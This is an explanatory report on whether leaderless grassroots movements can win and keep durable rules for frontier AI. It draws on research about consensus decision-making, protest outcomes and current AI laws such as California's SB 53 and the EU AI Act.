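# Can leaderless grassroots movements secure durable rules for frontier AI?

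## What is a leaderless movement, and what counts as a durable rule for frontier AI?

A leaderless movement is a protest movement in which no person or body has recognised authority to decide, speak or bargain for the whole. Occupy Wall Street, which began in a Manhattan park in September 2011, is the best-known recent example. Campaigners against nuclear power used similar methods in the 1970s, as did climate groups in the late 2010s. Since 2023 people have also protested over artificial intelligence, and some of them want governments to halt the development of more capable models. Whether a leaderless movement could obtain and keep such a rule depends a good deal on what "leaderless" and "obtain" mean, and people use both words loosely.

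### Three features and four forms

People commonly use "leaderless" to mean at least three different things: having no recognised leaders, having autonomous local groups, and deciding by consensus. A movement is decentralised if its local groups decide most things themselves, whether or not a centre coordinates them. In consensus decision-making, a proposal passes only if no participant maintains a formal objection, or "block".

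These features often occur together, but none of them implies the others. NATO decides by consensus but is not leaderless. A trade union can have an elected general secretary and still let its branches run their own disputes. The *gilets jaunes*, who occupied French roundabouts from November 2018 over a fuel tax, had no recognised leaders and disowned several people who offered to speak for them. Yet they did not generally decide by consensus.

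The distinction matters because each feature affects a campaign's prospects differently. If nobody has authority to bargain, a minister has nobody to make an offer to, and nobody can promise that the protests will stop in return. Local autonomy does not by itself create that problem. It lets groups carry on when the centre fails, but it also leaves the centre unable to stop a group from doing something foolish in the movement's name. Consensus affects how fast a group can answer an offer, and it lets a small minority refuse one. So a finding that "decentralised" movements win more or less often does not establish the effect of consensus or of having no leaders. People with free time, experience or press contacts steer many leaderless movements, which still count as leaderless as long as the other participants have not accepted those people's right to do so.

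Organisations can be roughly ranked by how much authority sits at the centre. Leaderless networks are at the low end, because people and groups share a name and a cause but no body can make decisions that bind them. In Occupy, for example, each camp held its own assembly, and no city's assembly had authority over another's.

A spokescouncil has a little more structure. It is made up of affinity groups, often of 5 to 20 people, who train, decide and act together. Each group sends a delegate to present its position and seek consensus with the other delegates. The Direct Action Network used this method to coordinate the 1999 blockade of the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. The method is workable for planning a blockade, but it makes negotiating a law slow because delegates cannot trade away a position without going back to their groups.

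In a federation, local groups keep their autonomy but accept shared documents and a coordinating centre. Extinction Rebellion in the United Kingdom, a climate group that began in 2018, roughly fits because any group that accepts its published principles can act under its name, while central teams plan the national actions. Staff-led groups, whose paid staff set strategy and speak for the group, are at the high end. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, is an example. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

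Movements change position on this scale over time. Occupy's New York camp added a spokescouncil within weeks of its start. Most causes also contain several forms of organization, with staff lobbying in the capital while a looser network protests. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them was responsible for any gains.

### Frontier AI and a pause

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that fit this description change within months, so lawmakers need a definition that does not go out of date. The European Union and California define it mainly by the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10^25 operations for the EU's strictest tier and 10^26 for California's law. The US government now uses a classified test of what a model can do in a cyberattack. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI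 until stated safety conditions are met. Because it would restrict building models, it goes further than any rule about how companies release the models they have built. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### A ladder of success

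Suppose a movement campaigns on AI for several years. What would count as success? The possible answers form a ladder with five rungs:

1. Attention: newspapers, voters and politicians take up the subject.
2. A promise: a government or company undertakes to act, with no legal duty to do so.
3. An enacted rule: a binding obligation is on the books.
4. An enforced rule: an authority investigates breaches and compels compliance.
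5. A surviving rule: the obligation is still in force after a change of government.

A durable rule, in the full sense, must also outlast the decline of the movement that sought it.

AI policy has an example of a rule that failed at the fifth rung. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required frontier laboratories to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). Because Biden had created the requirement without Congress, Trump could end it the same way.

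A rule's height on the ladder also doesn't show how much the rule demands. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. A committee analysis for the California Assembly calls the successor "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch", with transparency as the main instrument. A campaign can therefore climb higher by asking for less, and counting only enacted rules will miss what it gave up.

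The answer to the title question depends on which rung of the ladder counts as success. Leaderless movements often win attention, but far less often win enforced law. Much of the disagreement over Occupy comes from this difference. Admirers point to a changed public conversation, critics point to the lack of a statute, and they can both be right. For frontier AI, nobody can yet answer at the top rung because the rules are too new, so evidence about survival has to come from older movements, whose rules were made decades ago. Reaching the fourth rung also doesn't show that protest caused a rule, since protesters may have had little to do with it.

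### The main rules in December 2026

| Rule | Legal form | What it binds developers to do | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | EU regulation, directly binding in every member state; duties apply from August 2025 | Document the model, publish a summary of its training content, keep a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
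| California SB 53 | State statute, in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblower protections | California's legislature and governor; Congress, by overriding state law |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute, signed in December 2025, effective 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | New York's legislature and governor; Congress, by overriding state law |
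| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing; it sets up voluntary early access for the government | The president alone |
| Directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control directive of 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June | Deny foreign nationals access to the two models | The Commerce Department, which has done so |

The EU's rules are the hardest to undo because repeal would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and Council. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the core duties for general-purpose models, which already applied.

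SB 53 was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It is less clear whether the law has been enforced. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, while his department monitored the wider industry's compliance with Californian law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).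 An allegation of misleading the public can rest on ordinary consumer-protection law, so the suit counts as enforcement of SB 53 only to the extent that it relies on that statute.

Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, and SB 53 will then face its first change of governor. This is a mild test, because a new governor cannot repeal a statute alone. The federal government is the larger threat to both state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that set the administration against state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, but the Justice Department can challenge one in court. Following the order, the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

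Congress could override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later Senate draft would also override them, but in exchange it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A movement that had won SB 53 would need someone entitled to decide on its behalf whether exchanging that law for federal rules was a defeat or an advance.

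### The executive order and the export-control episode

On its face, Executive Order 14409 is no stronger than a promise. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that receive it before the public launch. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part.

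On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used other means. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive did not mention American customers, but it covered so many people, including some Anthropic employees, that the company disabled both models for everyone.

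Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. It argued that applying such a standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

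This directive does not contradict the order's disclaimer of licensing. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves departments' existing legal powers, including export control, untouched. Several analysts nevertheless concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this in late June, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer that model only to a few organisations vetted by the government. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, likewise called the framework voluntary "in name only".

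This is a persuasive description of the government's power over developers in mid-2026, but it does not show that there is a durable rule. The June directive was binding and took effect the same day, which puts it on the fourth rung, but it lasted eighteen days and ended under the administration that issued it. It restricted access to two finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next one, so it was not a pause either.

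Another weakness of the voluntary framework is that the administration did not publish it after finalising it in August 2026, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Campaigners cannot check whether officials are applying a rule they cannot read, and they would have trouble noticing if a later administration let it lapse.

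## How do groups without leaders decide, and where does the process fail?

Many groups that refuse to appoint leaders make decisions by consensus. Experienced groups follow a set procedure for this, and its rules explain much about what such groups can and cannot do.

### A consensus meeting

Suppose fifteen people are considering whether to blockade an office building on Monday morning. A facilitator runs the meeting but has no more say than anyone else. One member introduces the idea, the others share what they know, and somebody proposes that the group meet at seven and sit down in front of the main doors. Members first ask questions, such as whether there is a back entrance and what the police did last time. Then they raise concerns. One has a child to take to school, and another is in the country on a visa and cannot risk arrest. The group amends the proposal to start at nine and to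 give some members a job across the street.

The facilitator then tests for agreement. *Description of consensus flowchart*, a guide from the British training co-operative Seeds for Change, lists four responses. Participants can agree, state reservations but let the proposal pass, stand aside, or block. Those who stand aside cannot support the proposal but will let the others go ahead without them. A block is for a fundamental disagreement with the core of the proposal that discussion has not resolved, and a single one sends the group back to look for a new proposal. Seeds for Change also advises facilitators to send back a proposal that draws too many stand-asides. It advises them to ask who is against before asking who is in favour, because this order makes concerns easier to voice.

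Seeds for Change's *Short guide to consensus decision making* explains that the veto makes the whole group work on objections that a majority could otherwise outvote. Some groups soften the veto. *Making Decisions*, from the free-software project GNU Guix, gives anyone who wants to block a proposal a special responsibility for finding an alternative. In *Consensus Flow chart*, another guide, the options after a block include postponing the matter, dropping the proposal, and falling back on a vote or a random choice. A majority that knows it can vote later has less reason to accommodate an objector.

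### Affinity groups and spokescouncils

Quakers practised consensus in the 18th century, and abolitionists, suffrage groups and radical pacifists took it up later, according to the sociologist Francesca Polletta (2014) in *Participatory Democracy's Moment*. By the late 1960s many women's liberation groups had adopted it along with a distrust of leaders, and later activists borrowed feminist ideas about how a meeting should treat the people in it. The basic consensus model works well with up to about 20 people, according to Seeds for Change's *Consensus Flowchart*. Campaigners against nuclear power in the United States, with help from Quaker activists, extended it to larger groups by combining it with affinity groups and a spokescouncil.

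A group of 1,500 people planning to blockade a power station could form 100 affinity groups of 15, each sending a delegate to a spokescouncil. The delegates amend the plan, ask their groups whether they can live with the new version, and repeat this until no group maintains an objection. Only the 100 delegates have to talk in one room, but all 1,500 people have a say before they risk arrest. The antinuclear Clamshell Alliance, which later split, reached consensus among more than a thousand people. Campaigners against corporate globalisation also tended to make decisions in small groups and use large assemblies to share information, while many Occupy camps did the reverse.

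Affinity groups also make some agreement unnecessary. A group that dislikes a planned blockade can run a first-aid post or stay home, and the blockade goes ahead without it. This works for a protest because different groups can easily take different actions on the same day. They can't divide up a law this way, because a legislature passes a single text.

### The arithmetic of a veto

In a simple model, consensus becomes less likely as a group grows. If each of *n* people independently blocks a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that nobody blocks it and it passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.02, each person blocks an average of one proposal in 50. The table uses this value to compare consensus with a rule under which a proposal passes if at least 90% of those present do not object.

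| People in the meeting | Chance of passing under consensus | Chance of passing under a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | more than 99.9% |
| 200 | 2% | almost certain |

As a meeting grows, a proposal becomes less likely to pass under consensus, because each newcomer could veto it, but more likely to pass under a 90% threshold if on average 2% of people object. The share who object tends to be closer to 2% in a larger meeting, and blocking the proposal takes more than 10%. The threshold doesn't help when opposition is widespread. If each person objects with probability 0.15, a meeting of 200 will almost always fall short of 90% support.

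The model leaves out discussion, which is the main point of the procedure. Amendments lower *p* by meeting people's concerns. But for a meeting of 200 to do as well as the meeting of fifteen, *p* must fall from 2% to about 0.15%, and each person in the larger meeting has much less time to speak.

The model also treats people as independent, whereas members of a movement share friends, reading and outlook. If the 200 belong to ten circles of twenty who always think alike, they act as only ten possible blockers, and the chance of passing rises to 82%. Under the independent model, the Clamshell Alliance's agreement would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance, so its members must have been much more alike, or much more reluctant to block, than the model assumes. Relying on the average probability of blocking can also make agreement look too likely. If 199 people never block and one always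 does, the average is only 0.5%, but the meeting can never pass a proposal.

Reluctance to block a proposal is not always a good sign. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied a New England town meeting and a leftist collective. According to Polletta's summary of Mansbridge's findings, members tolerated unequal influence as long as everyone basically agreed. When they disagreed on something fundamental, the group either pressed dissenters into agreement or reached a stalemate.

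Delegation alone does not remove the problem. The 200 people could split into twenty affinity groups of ten. But if one member can block a group's position and one group can block the council's, the proposal still passes only if none of the 200 people blocks it, and the chance of that is still 2%. The odds improve only if the groups filter objections. If a group blocks only when at least two of its ten members object, the chance rises to 72%, though it falls to about 20% for a council that represents 1,000 people. Under this rule, individuals lose the veto that made the procedure attractive.

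Group size cannot fully explain why consensus fails. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which organised black voters in the American South, abandoned consensus in 1964 and 1965 after growing rapidly. Historians have usually blamed that growth, but *How Participatory Democracy Became White* (Polletta, 2005) disputes this. SNCC had grown dramatically in the previous year without harm to its procedures, and members attacked those procedures on local projects that often had fewer than a dozen people. Polletta argues that members blamed consensus for problems they found harder to confront, namely a shortage of convincing programmes and the dominance of white participants.

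### Hidden leaders and frozen tactics

Jo Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that groups claiming to have no leaders have them anyway. She was writing about the American women's liberation movement, in which she was active. In her account, any group that meets for long enough develops a structure, and without formal rules that structure follows friendships. Friends talk between meetings, listen to one another more closely and agree on things before the others arrive. People with full-time jobs rarely have time to join this inner circle. The members have no way to take away its power because they never granted it.

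The same thing happens in public when journalists want a spokesperson. If the movement won't choose one, they pick somebody quotable. Other members resent this "star" and attack her, and she leaves or stops feeling answerable to them. Freeman thought unstructured groups could work, but only if they had a specific task, a small and fairly similar membership, constant communication, and skills that more than one person has. A national campaign meets none of these conditions well. In the women's movement, formally organised bodies such as the National Organization for Women set the direction of national campaigns, and the looser groups could only choose whether to join.

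Freeman proposed a modest remedy in which members would delegate particular tasks democratically, hold the people they chose to account, rotate the jobs and share information widely. Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), defended small leaderless groups and called the essay destructive. Freeman relied on her own observations as a participant and did not systematically compare structured and unstructured groups. She was also criticizing the absence of formal rules, which is different from consensus. Many later activists effectively took her advice. *Participatory democracy in social movements* (Polletta, 2013) describes how they introduced facilitators, timekeepers and "vibes watchers", who monitor the mood of a meeting, to limit unacknowledged influence. These roles make meetings fairer, but they do not establish who speaks for the movement to journalists or ministers.

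In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes a weakness that better meetings might not cure, which she calls "tactical freeze". A movement with no accepted way to choose a new tactic keeps returning to its first one, because the original slogan or occupation was the only thing everyone had agreed on. After eighteen days of protest brought down President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, Egyptian activists spent two years trying to reoccupy Tahrir Square. The crowds were never as large again, and many of the young activists boycotted the first elections.

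Tufekci explains this partly by speed. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent six months arranging buses, renting a sound system and arguing over how radical one speaker could be. The work was tedious, but the people who did it learned to settle disputes and trust one another. Tufekci calls such gains "network internalities". Social media let a movement fill a square within days without this preparation, so it faces its first hard decision with no experience of making one.

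Tactical freeze fits her cases well, but they do not isolate its cause. Repression was severe in Egypt, and the Turkish government had strong control over the press, so movements with recognised leaders might also have failed there. The freeze is also not universal. In Spain, a small group broke away from the movement in the squares and founded a political party, Podemos, despite resistance from other participants.

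### Nobody to accept an offer

The bargaining problem is clearest in Tufekci's account of the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul. Protesters occupied the park to stop the government from redeveloping it. The government wanted to talk, but the occupiers had elected no representatives. It first invited a group that included television actors with no connection to the protest, and the occupiers jeered. A second group, made up of activists and leaders of non-governmental organisations, met the prime minister and returned with an offer to hold a national vote on the park's fate.

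Some people in the park thought they had won, and others suspected a trick. They split into forums of several hundred each and talked for about nine hours, but they had no way to make a binding decision. Some then took down their tents while others stayed. The prime minister announced that the government had made its offer and that the protesters should leave. Within hours, the police cleared the park. Government sources later told Tufekci that the lack of a negotiating partner had frustrated them but had also let them shape events to their liking.

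The occupiers had nobody who could accept the offer or end the protest in return. Officials have less reason to make a concession when nobody can promise that the protest will stop. Polletta notes that critics of leaderless protest also point out that police can use the absence of a leader as a pretext for refusing to negotiate at all.

Yet having nobody who can sell out gives a movement some protection. During the Tahrir protests, Mubarak's government invited Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page had helped to start them, to the presidential palace. He could concede nothing because he had no power over the protesters in the square, and Tufekci accepts that this may have helped the protest to survive. The bargaining problem also matters less when no bargain is needed, since a legislature can pass a law because voters want it, without the protesters' agreement. Recognised leaders cannot always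 make their members keep to a deal either. Union members, for example, sometimes strike without their officials' approval.

### What leaderless groups do well

Polletta's *Freedom Is an Endless Meeting*, a history of participatory democracy in American movements, is the fullest defence of deciding together. She argues that the practice has practical benefits as well as moral appeal. People who help make a decision are more willing to take risks for it, which matters a great deal if it may land them in jail. They also learn to weigh options and argue for them. And a discussion among many people may turn up a tactic that a few leaders would miss.

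SNCC, an important case for Polletta, was trying to build a movement among black southerners whom the authorities had shut out of politics. On local projects, an organiser would often present a problem and ask residents to work through the possible responses. Bob Moses, who led the work in Mississippi, later described meetings as a tool for giving people "ownership of the movement". The labour educator Myles Horton was stubborn about making people decide for themselves. In a passage from Polletta's book that appears in Enfascination's *The project of developing leaders when freedom is an endless meeting*, a strike committee he is advising demands that he tell it what to do. He refuses, even after one member pulls a gun, because giving in would teach the strikers to rely on him.

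Polletta acknowledges that these groups are fragile, and traces much of the trouble to the relationships on which activists have modelled their democracies: friendship, teaching and religious fellowship. Friends can settle many things without rules, but strangers who join later do not have the same trust. Her strongest evidence supports participation rather than leaderlessness, since SNCC had project heads and experienced organisers. A federation or a staff-led group could give its members much the same education if it let them make important decisions.

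The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine defended the structure of the wider movement rather than that of the meeting. They studied several movements around 1970, including Pentecostalism and Black Power, and found that the most common type of organisation was a network, not a bureaucracy or a shapeless crowd. *Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 2001) calls it a "segmentary, polycentric, and integrated network", or SPIN. "Segmentary" means it consists of many groups that divide, merge, grow and die. "Polycentric" means it has several leaders or centres of influence, often temporary and sometimes competing. "Integrated" means the groups are linked by travellers, overlapping memberships, shared reading and common opponents.

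Such a network is hard to suppress, since arresting or buying off one leader leaves the others in place. Different groups can appeal to different kinds of people, and one group's failed experiment need not damage the rest. This explains well how movements spread and survive, but surviving is not the same as winning a law, and Pentecostalism can flourish without any common decision. There may also be a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to study networks that grew than those that fell apart early.

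### Blocking, writing and defending a policy

None of these writers set out to explain how long laws last, so what their work implies for policy is partly inference. It suggests that leaderless movements are best suited to blocking things. People can oppose something together with little negotiation and for different reasons. Someone who fears for a job and someone who fears for humanity can oppose the same data centre without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Gerlach and Hine's network is well suited to this because the authorities cannot end the opposition by dealing with one group. Freeman would expect success mainly in small local campaigns with a definite task. Tufekci's cases suggest that much larger crowds can also succeed, provided they want only what first brought them together. Mubarak fell, and Gezi Park was still there when she wrote, although the protesters' broader aims of freer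 media and better representation went unmet.

By almost all accounts, writing a policy is harder. Freeman expected the ideas of an unstructured movement to spread widely, but thought that those requiring coordinated political power would not be carried out. Formally organised groups would have to draft the policy, and they would follow their own priorities. If Tufekci is right, an opening in the legislature may close while the movement is still repeating its first tactic. In a network like the one Gerlach and Hine described, one centre could draft a bill and another could denounce it.

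Polletta is less pessimistic, because groups can change. Many feminist organisations that faced pressure from funders kept consensus for some decisions and gave others to people with defined jobs. Slowness is a serious problem only when a group needs to act quickly. Polletta and Hoban (2016), in *Why Consensus?*, point out that it hardly troubled American pacifists in the 1940s and 1950s, who had no prospect of influence and were trying to keep a small group together. A movement does need to act quickly when a government is ready to listen, because that is when it could get a law.

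Defending a rule requires people to keep paying attention after the excitement has gone. Freeman warned that jobs people take on by default do not get done dependably, and reading draft amendments for ten years is that kind of job. On Polletta's account, members who feel that a victory is theirs have more reason to stay, and on Gerlach and Hine's, new groups can replace the ones that dissolve. A dormant network might revive to oppose outright repeal, since defenders need only refuse again. But if opponents offer to exchange the rule for something else, as in the Senate's draft AI bill, defenders have to judge a complicated trade and answer before the vote.

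## Do decentralised movements win less often across many cases?

Freeman and Tufekci drew their conclusions about leaderless groups from a few movements they knew well. Counting wins and losses across many movements can show whether those cases are typical. On the simplest count, loosely organised groups win much less often, but much of that gap is doubtful once researchers account for the groups' goals and when they pursued them. The narrower finding that groups that split tend to lose holds up better.

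### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known count is in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by the American sociologist William Gamson. In *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), Giugni still considered it perhaps the most systematic study of what makes movements effective. Gamson wanted to test the view that American politics was open to any group that organised and made its case. He took a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. A large proportion of them were trade unions.

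Gamson measured success in two ways, which Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, sets out. A group won "acceptance" if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won "new advantages" if the people it claimed to represent gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Together these give four possible outcomes:

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
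|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

Fuller's textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58% of the 53 groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. In another summary, Fuller reports that 49%, or about 26 groups, gained most or all of the advantages they sought. That leaves about five that won acceptance but little else, and 22 that won neither.

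Gamson counted a group as bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a list of members and at least three levels of internal division. He counted it as centralised if it had one dominant leader or some other central leadership, such as a committee. According to the essay *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), which cites Gamson's book, 75% of the groups with both features won new advantages, compared with 15% of the groups with neither.

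About 43% of the groups formally split, and these were less likely to succeed. Kretschmer notes that decentralised groups were far more likely to split than groups with a clear hierarchy, and later research on anti-war and anti-nuclear groups found a similar pattern. These findings suggest that a loose structure could lead to defeat by making splits more likely, since the losing side in a dispute may leave if nobody has the authority to settle it.

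The gap between 75% and 15% is large, but it rests on few cases. Dividing 53 groups by two yes-or-no features leaves an average of 13 per category, and in a category of that size one different outcome would change the success rate by almost eight percentage points. Gamson also studied organisations rather than whole movements, and his measure of centralisation does not record whether a group decided by consensus. If Occupy had existed in his period, he might have counted it as one group, as several, or not at all.

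### What survived the reanalyses

Gamson printed his data in the book, so other sociologists could reanalyse it. He had mostly compared percentages in tables, one or two features at a time. This method cannot separate the effect of a group's structure from the effect of its goals if, for example, loosely organised groups also tended to make more radical demands.

*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley 1979) used statistical methods that weigh many features together. It found that groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, while those with many strong alliances did better than groups that fought alone. In Giugni's summary, the most important predictor of success was having goals that did not involve displacing an opponent, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to penalise opponents.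 The summary does not list centralisation or bureaucracy as predictors.

John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross agreed with Gamson that what protesters controlled mattered more than outside support or circumstances. But according to Fuller's chapter, they found that centralisation and bureaucracy helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. Fuller suggests this is because opponents of a structured group can identify someone to talk to.

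The result changes what Gamson's figures imply for leaderless movements. Opponents can hardly recognise a movement's spokesman if it refuses to have one, so leaderless movements will do badly on acceptance almost by definition. Gerlach (1971) complained of a related bias among observers, who assumed that a central bureaucracy with a chain of command was the efficient way to organise. For a movement that wants a law, winning new advantages is a better test than acceptance. Gamson calls winning them without acceptance "preemption", and a leaderless movement could be content with that.

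Jack Goldstone made the most damaging criticism in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). He reworked the data and found that neither organisation nor tactics affected whether groups succeeded. A model in which every group had the same chance of success each year explained the results better. Successes clustered in periods of national crisis, and the yearly chance of success almost matched that of such a crisis. On this account, groups won when upheaval made the authorities ready to give way.

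Organisation could still matter in Goldstone's model, because a group has to exist when the crisis comes. If, for illustration, the chance of winning is 5% a year, a group that lasts three years has a 14% chance of winning, and one that lasts twenty years has a 64% chance. At any constant rate, a structure that doesn't improve a group's odds in a given year could still improve its overall odds by keeping it alive longer. Daniel Cress and David Snow's study of fifteen American organisations of homeless people fits this idea. Only five succeeded, and all five had survived for at least a year while meeting regularly and running campaigns.

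Gamson rejected Goldstone's criticism, and the two argued about it in print. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof tried to settle the matter by running the analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with corrections Goldstone had suggested, and one with their own corrections. Not trying to displace opponents and avoiding factional splits stood out as important for winning new advantages. Frey and colleagues also thought Goldstone had a point about circumstances, and called for a model that included both strategy and outside constraints.

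Avoiding splits is therefore the best-supported structural advantage in Gamson's data. Centralisation may help a group stay together, but the reanalyses give little reason to think that it wins new advantages by itself. Even the finding about splits is open to doubt, since members may quarrel because their campaign is failing. In a passage he recalls in *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981), Gamson admitted that to compare the groups at all, he had "ripped each from its historical context". Charles Tilly warned in the same paper that sociologists tend to turn fragile findings into accepted facts.

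### Campaigns to topple governments

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, uses a much larger dataset, but the campaigns in it had a different kind of goal. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupying power or win independence for a territory. Just over half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that nonviolent campaigns had an advantage because more people could join them, and because large, varied crowds made soldiers, officials and business leaders more likely to abandon the regime.

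The success rate has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s but only about a third since 2010. Campaigns had become more common but smaller, and governments had learned to divide and outlast them. Like Tufekci, Chenoweth also blamed the lack of preparation behind leaderless crowds that gather through social media. Such crowds tend to rely on street demonstrations and neglect strikes and other ways of withdrawing cooperation. Authorities can use the same platforms to watch protesters and spread false information.

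This explanation is plausible, but the fall in success rates does not prove it. Violent campaigns, which usually have commanders, did even worse after 2010, when fewer than one in ten succeeded. A cause that affects both violent and nonviolent campaigns, such as more skilful repression, would explain these results better than the spread of leaderless protest.

Nonviolent campaigns have also varied widely in how centralised they were. In a thesis, Yakhnis places the spontaneous Greek opposition to military rule in 1974 at the low end. Lebanon's Cedar Revolution, in which several groups took part without a central leadership, ranks higher, followed by the People Power campaign in the Philippines, which had an umbrella organisation. The Greek junta fell, Syrian troops left Lebanon, and Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines. But the junta had just caused a disastrous crisis in Cyprus, so the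 Greek protesters' lack of structure may have had little effect on the outcome.

The "3.5% rule" that activists often quote also comes from Chenoweth's data. No campaign in the original data failed once at least 3.5% of the country's population took part at its peak. In the United States today that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in the early 2010s, and cautioned against treating the figure as a law. Few campaigns have reached 3.5%, and most successful campaigns had fewer people. It is also unclear how much a large turnout causes success. People are more willing to join a protest when a government already looks weak, so a huge crowd may be partly a sign that the government is about to fall.

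There are further reasons not to apply the 3.5% figure to regulation. A campaign against a dictator can win when the army refuses to shoot, and the protesters need not agree on much beyond the dictator's departure. A campaign for regulation instead needs a working government to write a rule, fund an agency and pursue companies that break it. The goals in Gamson's data and Chenoweth's also barely overlap, because almost every campaign in Chenoweth's data sought to displace its opponent, a goal that usually failed in Gamson's. Neither the 3.5% figure nor the success rates show how many people it takes to pass a law on frontier AI.

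### What active local groups do

It is hard to hold other factors constant when comparing whole movements. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), by Kenneth Andrews, Marshall Ganz and colleagues, partly avoids this problem by comparing local groups within the Sierra Club, an American environmental association. The groups shared a name and a national body but differed greatly in how well they worked. The study surveyed the groups and their volunteer leaders, and looked at public recognition, members' involvement and the development of new leaders. Groups did better if they had money and a favourable location, but also if they had more committed activists, greater organisational capacity and a fuller programme of activities.

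The study suggests that what people do inside a local group matters even when the group has the same formal position as its neighbours. It is stronger evidence for the value of local activity than for that of central control, since all the groups belonged to the same federation-like body. It does not show that the better groups won more laws, because none of the three outcomes it measured was a policy.

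Hahrie Han, one of Andrews and Ganz's co-authors, developed the point in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). Han compared highly active local chapters of two national associations with less active ones and distinguished mobilising from organising. Mobilisers try to get as many people as possible to do something, such as sign a petition or attend a march. Organisers teach people to take responsibility, so that they can recruit and lead others. The most active chapters both mobilised and organised.

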